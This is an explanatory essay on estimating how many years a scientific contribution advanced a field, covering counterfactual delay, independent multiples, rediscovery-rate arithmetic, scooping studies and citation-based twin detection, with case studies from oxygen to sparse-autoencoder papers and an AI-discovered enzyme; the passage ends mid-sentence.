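# How to estimate how many years a contribution advanced a field

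## What does it mean to say that a contribution advanced a field by some years?

People often describe the effect of a scientific or technical contribution in years. A historian may write that a chemist put the study of gases ten years ahead, or a foundation may report that its grant brought a vaccine forward by two years. Such statements compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the contribution. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every figure for years advanced is an estimate. The methods for making these estimates come mostly from the history, sociology and economics of science, where scholars have argued for more than a century over how far discoveries depend on particular people.

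Funders and researchers can use the number to choose projects. A foundation gains little by funding a result that another laboratory will publish next spring, and a researcher gains little by spending her time on one. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, a technique that arrives two years earlier can be tested for two more years before more capable systems appear. But if the technique also makes AI products more useful, it may cause those systems to appear sooner.

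### Dates with and without the contribution

In an invented case, a biochemist named Hale leads a hospital team that develops a blood test for early kidney disease, and the test first works in 2013. A group abroad has been working on the same test with less money. If Hale's team had never existed, that group would have had a working test in 2017.

```
                    2013                                 2017
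With Hale's team    test works
Without the team                                         test works
                    |<-- counterfactual delay: 4 years -->|
```

The counterfactual delay, D, is the gap between T₁, the date the field reached a result, and T₀, the date it would have reached the same result without the contribution. Here, D = T₀ − T₁ = 2017 − 2013 = 4 years. When a contribution gets the field to the same result sooner, the effect is called a speed-up. D can also be zero, or even negative, since a celebrated result may draw people away from a quicker route. Because T₀ is a guess about events that never happened, a careful estimate gives a range of dates and indicates roughly how likely each is.

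The subtraction works only if both courses of events lead to the same result. Suppose the group abroad would have developed an ultrasound scan instead, hospitals would have bought the scanners and trained their staff on them, and the blood test would never have come into use. In that case, Hale's team changed what the field ended up with. This is a redirection, and D is undefined because T₀ does not exist. Many contributions both advance and redirect a field, and telling the two effects apart requires separate evidence.

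### Oxygen

Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772. Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774, and perhaps Antoine Lavoisier did so in 1775. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses these dates to separate what it calls impact and value, which people tend to confuse. A discovery's impact is the amount of later work that builds on it, which citation counts are meant to measure. Its value depends on how much sooner the world had it because of a particular person. The discovery of oxygen had a huge impact, but Scheele brought it forward by about two years at most, because without him chemists would have learned of oxygen from Priestley. Even that figure depends on the chronology one accepts, since the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas put both men's work in 1774 in their well-known 1922 list of independent discoveries.

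The example also shows that delays can't simply be added across people. By the essay's dates, removing Scheele alone delays the first discovery by two years. Removing Priestley alone doesn't delay it, since Scheele already had the gas. Removing both delays it by three years, until Lavoisier, if his claim holds. Adding each discoverer's separate delay therefore undercounts what the group did together.

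A short delay can also mean losing a large benefit. If a discovery yields a benefit every year once people have it, a two-year delay loses roughly two years of that benefit, which could be a great deal for something as useful as oxygen. But the loss is that large only if later work depended on Scheele, and the work of chemists who learned of the gas from Priestley did not.

The essay contrasts the discovery of oxygen with the work of Richard Montague, who largely created the field of formal semantics by bringing tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. Nobody else seemed about to do this, and the essay guesses that linguists would otherwise have gone without those tools for a long time. The evidence is much thinner than for oxygen, where Priestley provides a second date. For Montague there is only a judgement that logic and linguistics were far apart.

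In a reply to the essay, one reader doubts that the distinction is useful. The reader argues that in most contexts the total impact of an idea is what matters, and that the counterfactual figure teaches little beyond the advice to work in neglected areas rather than crowded ones. That seems right for someone writing a history of chemistry. It is less convincing for someone deciding whom to pay, because that person doesn't know how crowded an area is or how soon others working in it will reach the same result.

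### Choices that change the answer

The estimate that Hale's blood test advanced the field by four years depends on several decisions, the most obvious being what to remove. If the event to date is the first working test and the estimator removes only the 2013 paper, the delay is a few months, because Hale was going to present the result at a conference that autumn anyway. Without the grant that paid for the work, the team carries on with hospital money and succeeds in 2014, a year late. Without Hale herself, her colleagues finish in 2015. Only if the whole team is removed does the field have to wait until 2017 for the group abroad. Each figure is correct for what was removed, so a funder that quotes four years as the effect of its grant is quoting the effect of the whole team, when the effect of the grant was one year.

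When a person made many discoveries, no single number of years describes how much later they would have come without that person. Each discovery has its own delay, depending on who else was close to making it. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that other people would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them, each supplying a part. On this account, a genius greatly speeds up discovery.

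The number of years also depends on the milestone chosen. An idea, a working demonstration, regular use and the final benefit can be decades apart, and a contribution may bring some of them forward more than others. In the invented case, hospitals could not use the blood test routinely until a cheap automated analyser went on sale in 2018, which would have happened with or without Hale.

| Milestone | Actual date | Date without Hale's team | Counterfactual delay |
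|---|---|---|---|
| Idea for the test | 2010 | 2011 | 1 year |
| First working test | 2013 | 2017 | 4 years |
| Routine use in hospitals | 2019 | 2020 | 1 year |
| Measurable fall in deaths | 2024 | 2025 | 1 year |

The team was four years ahead in the laboratory, but patients benefited only one year earlier because most of the lead was spent waiting for the analyser.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is a real case with a much wider gap. He reported his results in 1865, but biologists made little of them until Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at similar findings in 1900. Without Mendel, the idea would have appeared 35 years later, but the date when biologists began to use it would hardly have changed. Merton thought cases like this, in which a published finding doesn't become part of the science until somebody makes it again, were common enough to matter. He also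 resisted calling the additional discoverers superfluous, because a result is more likely to be noticed when several people report it. Removing a later discoverer may therefore delay adoption without changing the date of discovery.

An estimator must also specify what other people do with the time and money that the change frees. If Hale's team had never existed and its budget had gone to the group abroad, that group might have finished in 2015, which would cut the delay from four years to two. If the budget had gone to dialysis research instead, the blood test would still have come in 2017, but better dialysis would have come sooner, so "four years" would overstate what patients would have lost. The estimator must also count what people did with the time and money that Hale's work actually freed. When she published, the group abroad gave up its own test and began studying transplant rejection,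 so whatever it found there by 2017 is among the benefits of her speed-up.

People disagree about how much that freed time is worth. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* treats a runner-up's overlapping effort as waste. Another reply to the essay argues that none of it is wasted, because a group that had almost reached a result can understand and use it immediately, and having several such groups makes it more likely that they will reach the next discovery or branch out in different directions. Each position can be true of different problems. A near miss leaves people better prepared, so the estimate should not treat the group abroad in 2013 as having simply lost some years.

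### Are discoveries "in the air"?

People have long disagreed about whether counterfactual delays are usually months or decades. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, among them calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Merton called these multiples, and called discoveries with only one known discoverer singletons. Ogburn and Thomas took the number of multiples as a sign that discoveries depend heavily on the existing stock of knowledge. Kelly (2010) quotes their comment on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" If existing knowledge makes discoveries nearly inevitable, almost nobody's absence would delay a field for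 long. The legal scholar Lemley defends a modern version of this view for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He cites surveys in which nearly all significant inventions have two or more nearly simultaneous inventors, and he attributes many of the remaining singletons to an accident or an experimental error.

Merton went further. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, and that singletons are what need special explanation. Once one scientist announces a result, the others who were working towards it stop, so the record shows a single discoverer for what was a forestalled multiple. According to the historian Brooke's summary, Merton's evidence was the behaviour of scientists, above all their concern for priority. They keep early work secret,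 rush into print and quarrel over who was first, as if they expect someone else to get there before them. Darwin is the obvious example, since Wallace very nearly did.

This is good evidence that scientists believe they have rivals, but weaker evidence that the rivals existed in any given case, and it doesn't show how far behind they were.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the management scholar Michaël Bikard recalls that other writers "pilloried" the list for imprecision about what makes two discoveries the same. Some entries support this criticism, such as one that credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries later. Ogburn and Thomas knew of the problem. They marked doubtful claims with a question mark, and they left out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino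 and William Harvey seemed to them too different. Loose matching is a particular problem for an estimate in years because, if a cruder device counts as the same invention, its date becomes the counterfactual date and the estimated delay is too short.

Another complaint is that the list leaves out ideas that only one person had. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of striking cases proves only that multiples are possible. Measuring how common they are requires counting all the ideas in a field. Studies that attempt this for academic papers mostly find multiples in a few per cent of cases or fewer.

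Merton was more careful about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are still "poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. He therefore warned funders that if they cut supposedly duplicate grants until one is left, a discovery that looked certain because many people were pursuing it may not arrive for years.

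A genuine multiple puts an upper limit on the delay. If Priestley would have worked as he did without Scheele, chemists would still have had oxygen by 1774. A singleton gives no such limit because, as Clancy points out, the people capable of making a discovery again are likely to hear of it and turn to something else. A result whose rivals were a year behind can therefore leave the same published record as one that nobody else would have found for fifty years.

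## How does the rate of independent rediscovery translate into years?

When only one team made a discovery, there is no rival's date from which to calculate a delay. An estimator can instead use how often two teams in the field do the same work to calculate how long a typical discovery would have been delayed if its discoverer had dropped it. Clancy does this in a few lines of arithmetic. The resulting delays are often several decades, but they depend on a rate that nobody has measured directly.

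### The arithmetic of a constant rate

The rediscovery rate, h, is the probability per year that someone else makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet. Suppose h is 2.5 per cent. The chance that nobody has made the discovery is 97.5 per cent after one year and 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95 per cent, after two. If h never changes, the chance after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ.

The median delay is the time by which the discovery has an even chance of having been made. Setting (1 − h)ᵗ equal to one half gives t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h), which is close to 0.69/h when h is small. The mean delay is the sum of the chances that the discovery is still missing at the start of each year, 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which equals 1/h. At 2.5 per cent a year, the median is 28 years and the mean is 40. The mean is longer because a few discoveries take extremely long to reappear, and at this rate 8 per cent would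 still be missing after a century.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still missing after 20 years | Median delay (years) | Mean delay (years) | Average years lost in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 87 | 125 | 19 |
| 2% | 67% | 35 | 50 | 17 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 28 | 40 | 16 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 | 33 | 15 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The last column shows how many of the first 20 years the world would spend without the discovery, on average, calculated as (1 − (1 − h)²⁰)/h. This figure is often more useful than the median delay because few funders count benefits a century away, and it is much less sensitive to errors in h. Raising the rate from 0.8 to 3 per cent cuts the median delay from 87 years to 23, but the loss within 20 years only from 19 years to 15. A funder with a short horizon therefore mainly needs to know whether the rate is closer to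 3 per cent or 10 per cent.

### How often do teams duplicate each other?

Clancy takes his rate from studies of scooping, which happens when a rival publishes a result before the team working on it can. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom of 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. More than 60 per cent said another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes the average respondent was halfway through a project, so he doubles the latter figure to about 2.5 per cent per project.

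The two answers are consistent if a typical respondent had completed about 40 projects, because 40 independent risks of 2.5 per cent give a 64 per cent chance of at least one scoop. If the typical respondent had completed only 20, the risk per project would need to be about 5 per cent. The length of a project matters just as much. Clancy's main calculation assumes a risk of 2 to 3 per cent per one-year project, which leaves 54 to 67 per cent of ideas still missing after 20 years. If projects last two years and carry the same risk, 74 to 82 per cent are still missing.

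Structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has better records. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams finished the structure of the same protein without seeing each other's results. These include teams that never published.

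In one race that Hill and Stein studied, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures of an enzyme complex a week apart in the spring of 2013. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, other biologists would have waited about two more months. Across the races for which Hill and Stein had full dates, the losing team's structure came out on average a little over four months after the winner's. Few other sources come this close to measuring a counterfactual delay directly.

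Hill and Stein put the chance that a rival would beat a finished structure to publication at 2.9 per cent. Clancy, who worked from an earlier version of their paper, considers this close to Hagstrom's 2.5 per cent. But Hagstrom's figure applies to a whole project, while Hill and Stein's covers only the interval between deposit and release, usually two to six months. If the same risk continued all year, 2.9 per cent in six months would become about 6 per cent a year, and 2.9 per cent in two months would become about 16 per cent. The median delay would then be between 4 and 12 years instead of 28.

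These shorter delays are as uncertain as Clancy's. A team that has just finished a structure has shown that it can be solved with current methods, so the risk of a rival is probably higher in those months than in the years before. On the other hand, the 2.9 per cent average includes many structures of proteins that had already been solved, for which no team could still be first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) included only the first structure of each protein, and found that in about 7 per cent of cases another team had already finished when the winner published. The winner saved the field a few months in those cases, but for the other 93 per cent we know only that no rival had got as far as depositing a structure.

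Many rivals were close to that point. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data, typically a year or two before deposit. Among the losing teams that Hill and Stein could date, 979 had deposited when the winner published, and 1,778 had collected their data but not yet deposited. The true number in the earlier stage must be higher, because teams that gave up before depositing are not in the archive.

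The teams that lost at this earlier stage published 2.1 years after the winner on average. That gap is not a reliable measure of how far the winner advanced the field, because the teams changed their papers once they knew they had lost. They added further proteins, wrote more about what the protein does, and took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing. If all of that extra time was a reaction to losing, the typical rival had been about nine months behind. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the losing teams could also use the winner's structure as a template, which made part of their work easier. The second paper's date is therefore a poor substitute for T₀ whenever the second team had time to react to the first paper.

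The count of races also depends on how alike two results must be. Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if at least 50 per cent of their amino acid sequences matched, and a stricter rule would have found fewer races. But they also left out the cases with the shortest counterfactual delay, which were pairs of structures that became public within two weeks of each other, including papers that an editor had published side by side.

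They also compared the records with a survey of 822 structural biologists, who guessed on average that a very promising finished project had a 27 per cent chance of being scooped before publication. In the most comparable part of the archive, which covers work connected with the journals *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 8 per cent of projects were scooped. Some of the gap may come from respondents who had looser kinds of overlap in mind, and only 9 per cent of the scientists invited replied. Still, the result weakens Merton's case for forestalled multiples, which relied on scientists' fear of rivals, because scientists in at least this field seem to expect to be scooped about three times as often as they are.

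The evidence of a match is cruder in other fields. Clancy describes a study in which Painter and co-authors looked at evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary ideas to health. They listed the technical words that appeared in the field's papers up to 2006, then looked for new ones between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that reappeared in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates independent discovery, since one author may have written several of the papers, and guesses the true figure is 2 or 3 per cent. Two authors can also borrow the same word for different purposes.

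Patents give much lower figures. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an interference proceeding to decide between them. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions issued between 1998 and 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every case involved a true duplicate, the rate would be only about 0.02 per cent. The count excludes inventors who were working on the same thing but stopped before filing.

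Data on rejected patent applications cover a longer period. In figures Clancy cites, examiners used about 14 per cent of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017 as not new. Many applicants get round such a rejection by narrowing their claims. From a separate set of applications, Clancy works out that at most 57 per cent of these rejections could have ended the application. So at most 8 per cent of the patents (0.14 × 0.57) had a serious duplicate filed in the later decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

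He treats the 8 per cent as a rough ceiling, but it applies only to duplicates that reached an examiner. It leaves out inventors who searched the register, found the earlier patent and gave up, and who would have made the invention if that patent had never existed. It also includes applicants who had read the earlier patent and tried to adapt it. A rule change in 2000 provides some evidence on the inventors who gave up. The patent office began publishing many applications 18 months after filing instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. According to a study that Clancy cites, earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. This suggests that some inventors stop when they learn of a rival's work, though most of the clashes continued.

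### Why important ideas are different

An average rate can be badly misleading if some ideas are much more likely to be rediscovered than others. Suppose that a quarter of the ideas in a field have a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a year and nobody would ever rediscover the rest. The average is 2.5 per cent, as before, but after 20 years 78 per cent of the ideas are still missing, compared with 60 per cent if every idea had the average rate. Most of those missing ideas will never arrive. The average is therefore not much help for a particular idea. The estimator has to decide which group the idea belonged to, and the most obvious clue is whether people could see beforehand that it would matter.

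Hill and Stein tested whether projects with more potential attract more competition. They predicted how many citations each new protein structure would receive in its first three years, using only facts that a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams raced each other to solve less than 6 per cent of the structures with the lowest predicted citations and more than 10 per cent of those with the highest. They also ran an experiment in which researchers in several fields read a project description that was randomly assigned to present its potential as higher or lower. Those who read of higher potential expected more competition.

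Clancy collects other evidence that points the same way. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work attracted more citations were more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival. Patent examiners are also more likely to cite a valuable patent than an ordinary one as grounds for rejecting a later application. Clancy concludes that if people can see that an idea will be important, there is a good chance that several of them are pursuing it. He illustrates this with a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a year, at which only 12 per cent of ideas would still be missing after 20 years. He considers ideas most at risk when they turn out to be important but few people expected them to be. Hardly anyone is working on them, so if one scientist gives up, the next may not come along for decades.

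The direction of this effect seems well supported, but the 10 per cent is an assumption. Hill and Stein found that structures near the top of the range of predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. If that difference carried over to the rediscovery rate, it would raise the rate from 2.5 per cent to 4 per cent and cut the median delay from 28 years to 17. A median of 7 years would require the rate to quadruple to 10 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured the real difference, but it could be that large, because counting only late races misses teams at earlier stages and because a major result in another field may attract far more people than a promising protein does.

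There may also be many important ideas that few people anticipate. The facts available beforehand explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in the structures' citation rankings. That figure understates what people could have foreseen, because an experienced biologist knows things that the statistical model leaves out. Even so, an estimator cannot assume from a paper's later fame that others were competing to write it. She needs evidence from before publication, such as a prize for solving the problem, grant applications that mention it, or a list of open questions that includes it.

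Crowded races also affect the quality of early results. Hill and Stein found that scientists finished the more promising structures over two months faster than the less promising ones, but that the more promising structures fitted the experimental data less well. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. The winner of such a race may therefore have brought forward a rough structure by a few months without bringing forward an accurate one.

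### When the rate changes

Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but modest trends in h have large effects. If h varies from year to year, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after t years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). Suppose the rate starts at 2.5 per cent and grows by 20 per cent a year, so that it is 3 per cent in the second year. It passes 10 per cent in the ninth year, and the median delay is about 10 years, compared with 28 at a constant 2.5 per cent. If the rate shrinks by 20 per cent a year instead, there is an 88 per cent chance that nobody ever makes the discovery, so there is no median delay.

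Clancy considers it plausible that the rate of rediscovery rises over time, and also that it falls. It may rise because a missing piece becomes easier to see as people fill in the knowledge around it. Cheaper instruments and more researchers would also raise the rate, as would a sudden need, such as when the COVID-19 pandemic drew many structural biologists to the proteins of a single virus. The rate could fall if researchers adopt a method that makes the old question uninteresting, or if the few people with the right combination of skills retire without training anyone else.

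Mendel's laws are a rough example of a rising rate. Other biologists kept looking because his report was neglected, so the 35 years until 1900 are close to a true measure of how long rediscovery took. A constant rate of about 3 per cent a year could easily produce a wait that long. But three rediscoveries came in 1900, and at that rate the chance of two more independent rediscoveries within a year of the first is less than one in a thousand. Either one biologist's announcement hurried the others into print, or the rate had risen a long way by 1900.

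Ogburn and Thomas's view of invention amounts to an extreme version of this, in which the rate is close to zero until the necessary knowledge exists and then becomes very high. If they are right about a particular discovery, the delay depends mostly on how long before that point the contributor made it. Someone who assembles the parts of an electric railway as soon as the motors are good enough gains the field a few months, while someone who does the same work 20 years before others have the parts may gain it 20 years. Neither figure could be estimated from an average scooping rate.

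The rate of scooping among active projects may be a poor guide to what would happen to an abandoned one. A scooping study includes only questions that at least one team has chosen to work on, usually because the tools are ready and the answer seems worth having. It counts rivals who had already started, but if a discovery were missing for 20 years, whether someone else made it would depend largely on people who had not started yet, some of them still at school. The study would also rarely count a rival who was three years behind, although three years is a short delay when estimating how far a contribution advanced a field.

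The absence of the first team may also change what the others do. According to Hill and Stein, the early crystallographers were a small community with an honour system that discouraged anyone from taking up a protein that another laboratory was known to be working on. Such a custom would have led to few scoops, so the rediscovery rate would have looked low. But if the laboratory had dropped the protein and told its colleagues, some of them would have been free to start on it the next day. The reason for dropping it also matters, because colleagues may see an opportunity if they hear that the laboratory lost its grant, but will probably choose a different protein if they hear that it spent five years failing to grow a usable crystal.

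## How do you check whether someone else was about to do the same work?

An average rate of rediscovery cannot show whether a particular contributor had a rival. To find out, an estimator has to look for people who were working towards the same result, learn how far they had got, and check that they would have carried on without the contribution. If a rival passes these checks, the estimator can use their work to estimate T₀ directly.

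### Searching for a rival

The estimator begins by writing down the core result in one sentence, narrowly enough for a specialist to judge whether another piece of work contains it. Many disputes over independent discovery are about how to define the result, as Bikard (2013) shows in a review in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that "the" electric telegraph on Ogburn and Thomas's list was several different telegraphs. Yehuda Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation had given different answers to different problems, and that their work looked identical only in hindsight. Don Patinkin found that the economists credited with anticipating Keynes's *General Theory* had held parts of it without making them their central message. Someone who mentions an idea in passing might have taken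 many years to develop it, so the date of the mention is a poor estimate of T₀.

The sentence can also be too narrow. No two teams use the same samples, instruments and wording, so a detailed enough description makes every contribution unique. A practical test is whether the people who built on the original work could have built on the other work instead. If a rival of Hale's team had measured a different protein but detected kidney disease just as early, the rival's work would have served doctors almost as well, but it would not have served a company hoping to make a drug against Hale's protein.

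The next step is to search under other names. *All roads lead to Rome* (2024) compares the references and citations of two discoveries that different groups made independently. In 2000, three geneticists published a method that treats each person's genome as a mixture drawn from several ancestral populations. In 2003, three computer scientists published latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. The mathematics is nearly the same, but someone searching for "topic models" would miss the genetics paper. Searching for the problem and the equations instead of the name helps, as does asking people in neighbouring fields what they would call the result.

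Publication dates are often too late to be useful, because a team may have had its result for a year or more before publishing. Other records give earlier dates, though each has weaknesses.

| Record | What its date shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The authors had a complete draft | They may have added the result in a later version |
| Journal's "received" date | The authors had submitted a draft | Some journals restart the clock when authors resubmit |
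| Patent application | The inventor had something to claim | The claims may cover things that nobody has yet made work |
| Thesis | A student had written up the result | The university may keep the thesis closed for years |
| Talk or poster | The group had something to report | The abstract may promise results that came later |
| Code history | When the authors wrote each part | They may have uploaded everything at the end |

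The last step is to interview the most likely rivals, including researchers who published the closest earlier work, people who applied for the same grants, and doctoral students who suddenly changed topic. The estimator asks when they started, what was already working, and when and why they stopped, and requests a dated document to support each answer. The reason for stopping matters most. A group that gave up because it had read the contributor's paper would probably have continued without it, whereas a group that ran out of money would have stopped anyway.

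Merton trusted later discoverers who admitted that someone else got there first, because scientists have every reason to claim originality. That argument doesn't extend to claims about unfinished work. A scientist who says she was six months from a result when a rival published loses nothing by saying so, and nobody can prove her wrong. A notebook or an email from the time is better evidence than her recollection.

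### Finding twins in the citations

Bikard found a way to search for independent discoveries in large numbers without judging how similar two pieces of science are. He looked for papers that later authors keep citing together in the same parenthesis. A reader needs only one source for a fact, so authors who keep citing two are probably dividing the credit for one idea. Bikard relied on a study by the sociologist Susan Cozzens of the opiate receptor, the molecule in the brain to which drugs such as morphine attach. She found that later authors treated four teams as its co-discoverers and divided the credit among them by citing them together.

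In the first version of the method, Bikard took 42,106 articles that 15 leading scientific and medical journals published between 2000 and 2010. He listed every pair of papers that at least one of these articles cited together, then used a series of filters to remove pairs unlikely to be twins.

| Condition | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| At least one article cites both papers | 17,050,914 |
| The papers came out no more than one calendar year apart | 3,838,265 |
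| They have no author in common | 3,540,463 |
| Each has at least five citations from the 42,106 articles | 449,417 |
| More than half of the articles that cite either paper cite both | 2,320 |
| The program could read at least three of the articles that cite both | 1,825 |

The fifth filter uses a measure called the Jaccard index. For papers i and j, it is the number of articles that cite both, divided by the number that cite at least one:

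J = both / (citations of i + citations of j − both)

If 60 articles cite the first paper, 50 cite the second and 40 cite both, the index is 40 / (60 + 50 − 40), or 57 per cent, and the pair is kept. The average index among the 449,417 pairs was 7.3 per cent.

A high index can also mean that two papers are complementary, such as one that identifies a gene and another that describes how to measure it. So in the last step a program scanned the citing articles and kept only the pairs that they consistently cited side by side, usually within the same parentheses. Bikard ended up with 578 discoveries by 1,246 teams. A later version, described in *Idea Twins*, produced 10,927 pairs from PubMed, a database of the biomedical literature.

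Bikard checked the pairs in several ways. According to Clancy, the two papers in a pair tend to have similar texts and close publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back, which can be an editor's way of acknowledging a tie. Bikard and Marx give an example in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*. In the August 1998 issue of *Cell*, a team in Boston and another in Dallas both reported, on consecutive pages, that a protein called BID carries a cell's death signal to its mitochondria. Journals published 46 per cent of the 578 discoveries back to back.

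The similar wording is the most convincing of these checks because the program never compared the two papers' texts. Close dates prove little because the first version accepted only papers from the same or adjacent years. Back-to-back publication is only partly independent evidence, since readers who find two papers side by side are more likely to cite them side by side. Bikard and Marx also warn that some papers printed together report different discoveries.

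The method finds only a small and unusual share of twins. Clancy notes that each paper needs at least five citations and that the full text of at least three joint citations must be available. Even Cozzens's example might fail, because only 47 per cent of the articles that cited any of the four opiate receptor teams cited more than one. Bikard deliberately chose a strict threshold, preferring to miss real twins rather than include false ones. The method is also bound to miss twins in separate fields, because few authors cite both.

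The date filter is the most serious restriction for an estimate in years. Two papers in adjacent calendar years are less than two years apart, so the first version could never find a rival who was five years behind. If you're assessing only one contribution, you can avoid this by doing the last step by hand. You read a few dozen later papers that cite the contribution and note which other works are cited in the same parenthesis, whatever their dates.

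### Were the two teams independent?

A second team's date is a good estimate of T₀ only if that team would have reached the result without the contribution. Two papers can look like independent discoveries even if one depended on the other, or both depended on something the estimator is removing.

One check is whether any person links the two teams. A shared adviser may have suggested the same project to two students, or a researcher may have moved between the laboratories and taken the idea along. Author lists, acknowledgements and employment histories show most of these links. Results can also spread before publication through referees, grant panels and conference audiences. The estimator should find out when the second team could first have seen the first team's work, then look for dated evidence that the second team had the result before then. An identical mistake in both papers strongly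 suggests that one team copied from the other. In a study that Bikard describes, the management scholar Christopher Voss checked 17 inventions of software for shipping agents in a similar way, by interviewing the inventors and going through the journals they had been reading at the time.

The teams may also have responded to the same public prompt. Bikard attributes many coincidences to a common scientific frontier and to ways of seeing the world that people far apart can share. A shared prompt isn't a problem if it would have existed without the contributor. INSEAD Knowledge reports that more than 150 teams were looking for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. They were all responding to the same virus, and without any one team, the virus and the other teams would still have been there. But if the contributor's own earlier paper prompted the second team, the second team's date can't be used to estimate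 when the work would have been done without the contributor.

The estimate of team A's contribution depends on whether team B relied on A's work. Whether A relied on B affects how much credit A deserves but not the estimate, because B would have had the result either way.

### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

Two AI safety papers show how much these connections can change an estimate. Researchers studying what a language model computes often find that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a large set of new units, with a penalty that keeps most of the units off at any moment.

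Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. On 4 October, the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Cunningham's team used small open models, while Anthropic's studied one layer of 512 neurons in much greater depth. Both teams reported that the features their sparse autoencoders found were easier to interpret than the neurons. If that is the core result, removing Cunningham's paper would have delayed it by 19 days, and removing Anthropic's would not have delayed it at all.

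However, the two papers have common predecessors. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied superposition in very small networks and discussed sparse coding, an older technique from neuroscience, as a way to undo it. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted early results in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharkey later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, and members of that team posted replications and further results in June and July 2023. Anthropic's researchers could not have done their study in the 19 days after Cunningham's paper appeared, but they could have read the earlier posts while they were working.

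As with Hale's blood test, the answer depends on what the estimator removes. If she removes only the September paper, the delay is a matter of weeks. If she removes everything Sharkey and Cunningham's group did from late 2022, the delay could be longer, because Anthropic would have had less public evidence that the approach was promising. If she removes all of Anthropic's work on superposition, she can no longer use the date of Cunningham's paper as the counterfactual date, because that paper built partly on Anthropic's work.

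Searching for the same idea under another name turns up a possible substitute. *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, by Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), used sparse coding to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. Co-author Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist, had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s. This paper makes it likely that somebody would have tried the idea on language models without Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that many others would have taken it up, since it did not lead to as much follow-up work as Anthropic's did.

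Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results since then. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied them to much larger models and found millions of units, many of which people could interpret. But in March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests, and gave the approach lower priority. DeepMind still released a large new set of sparse autoencoders that December. Getting a method a few weeks earlier is worth little if it turns out to have few practical uses.

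### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* a finding that it credited to its AI model, Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Copies of Claude examined reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. In some large viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found an unusual series of DNA repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 agents worked for 21 hours on a search that would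 take an expert weeks or months.

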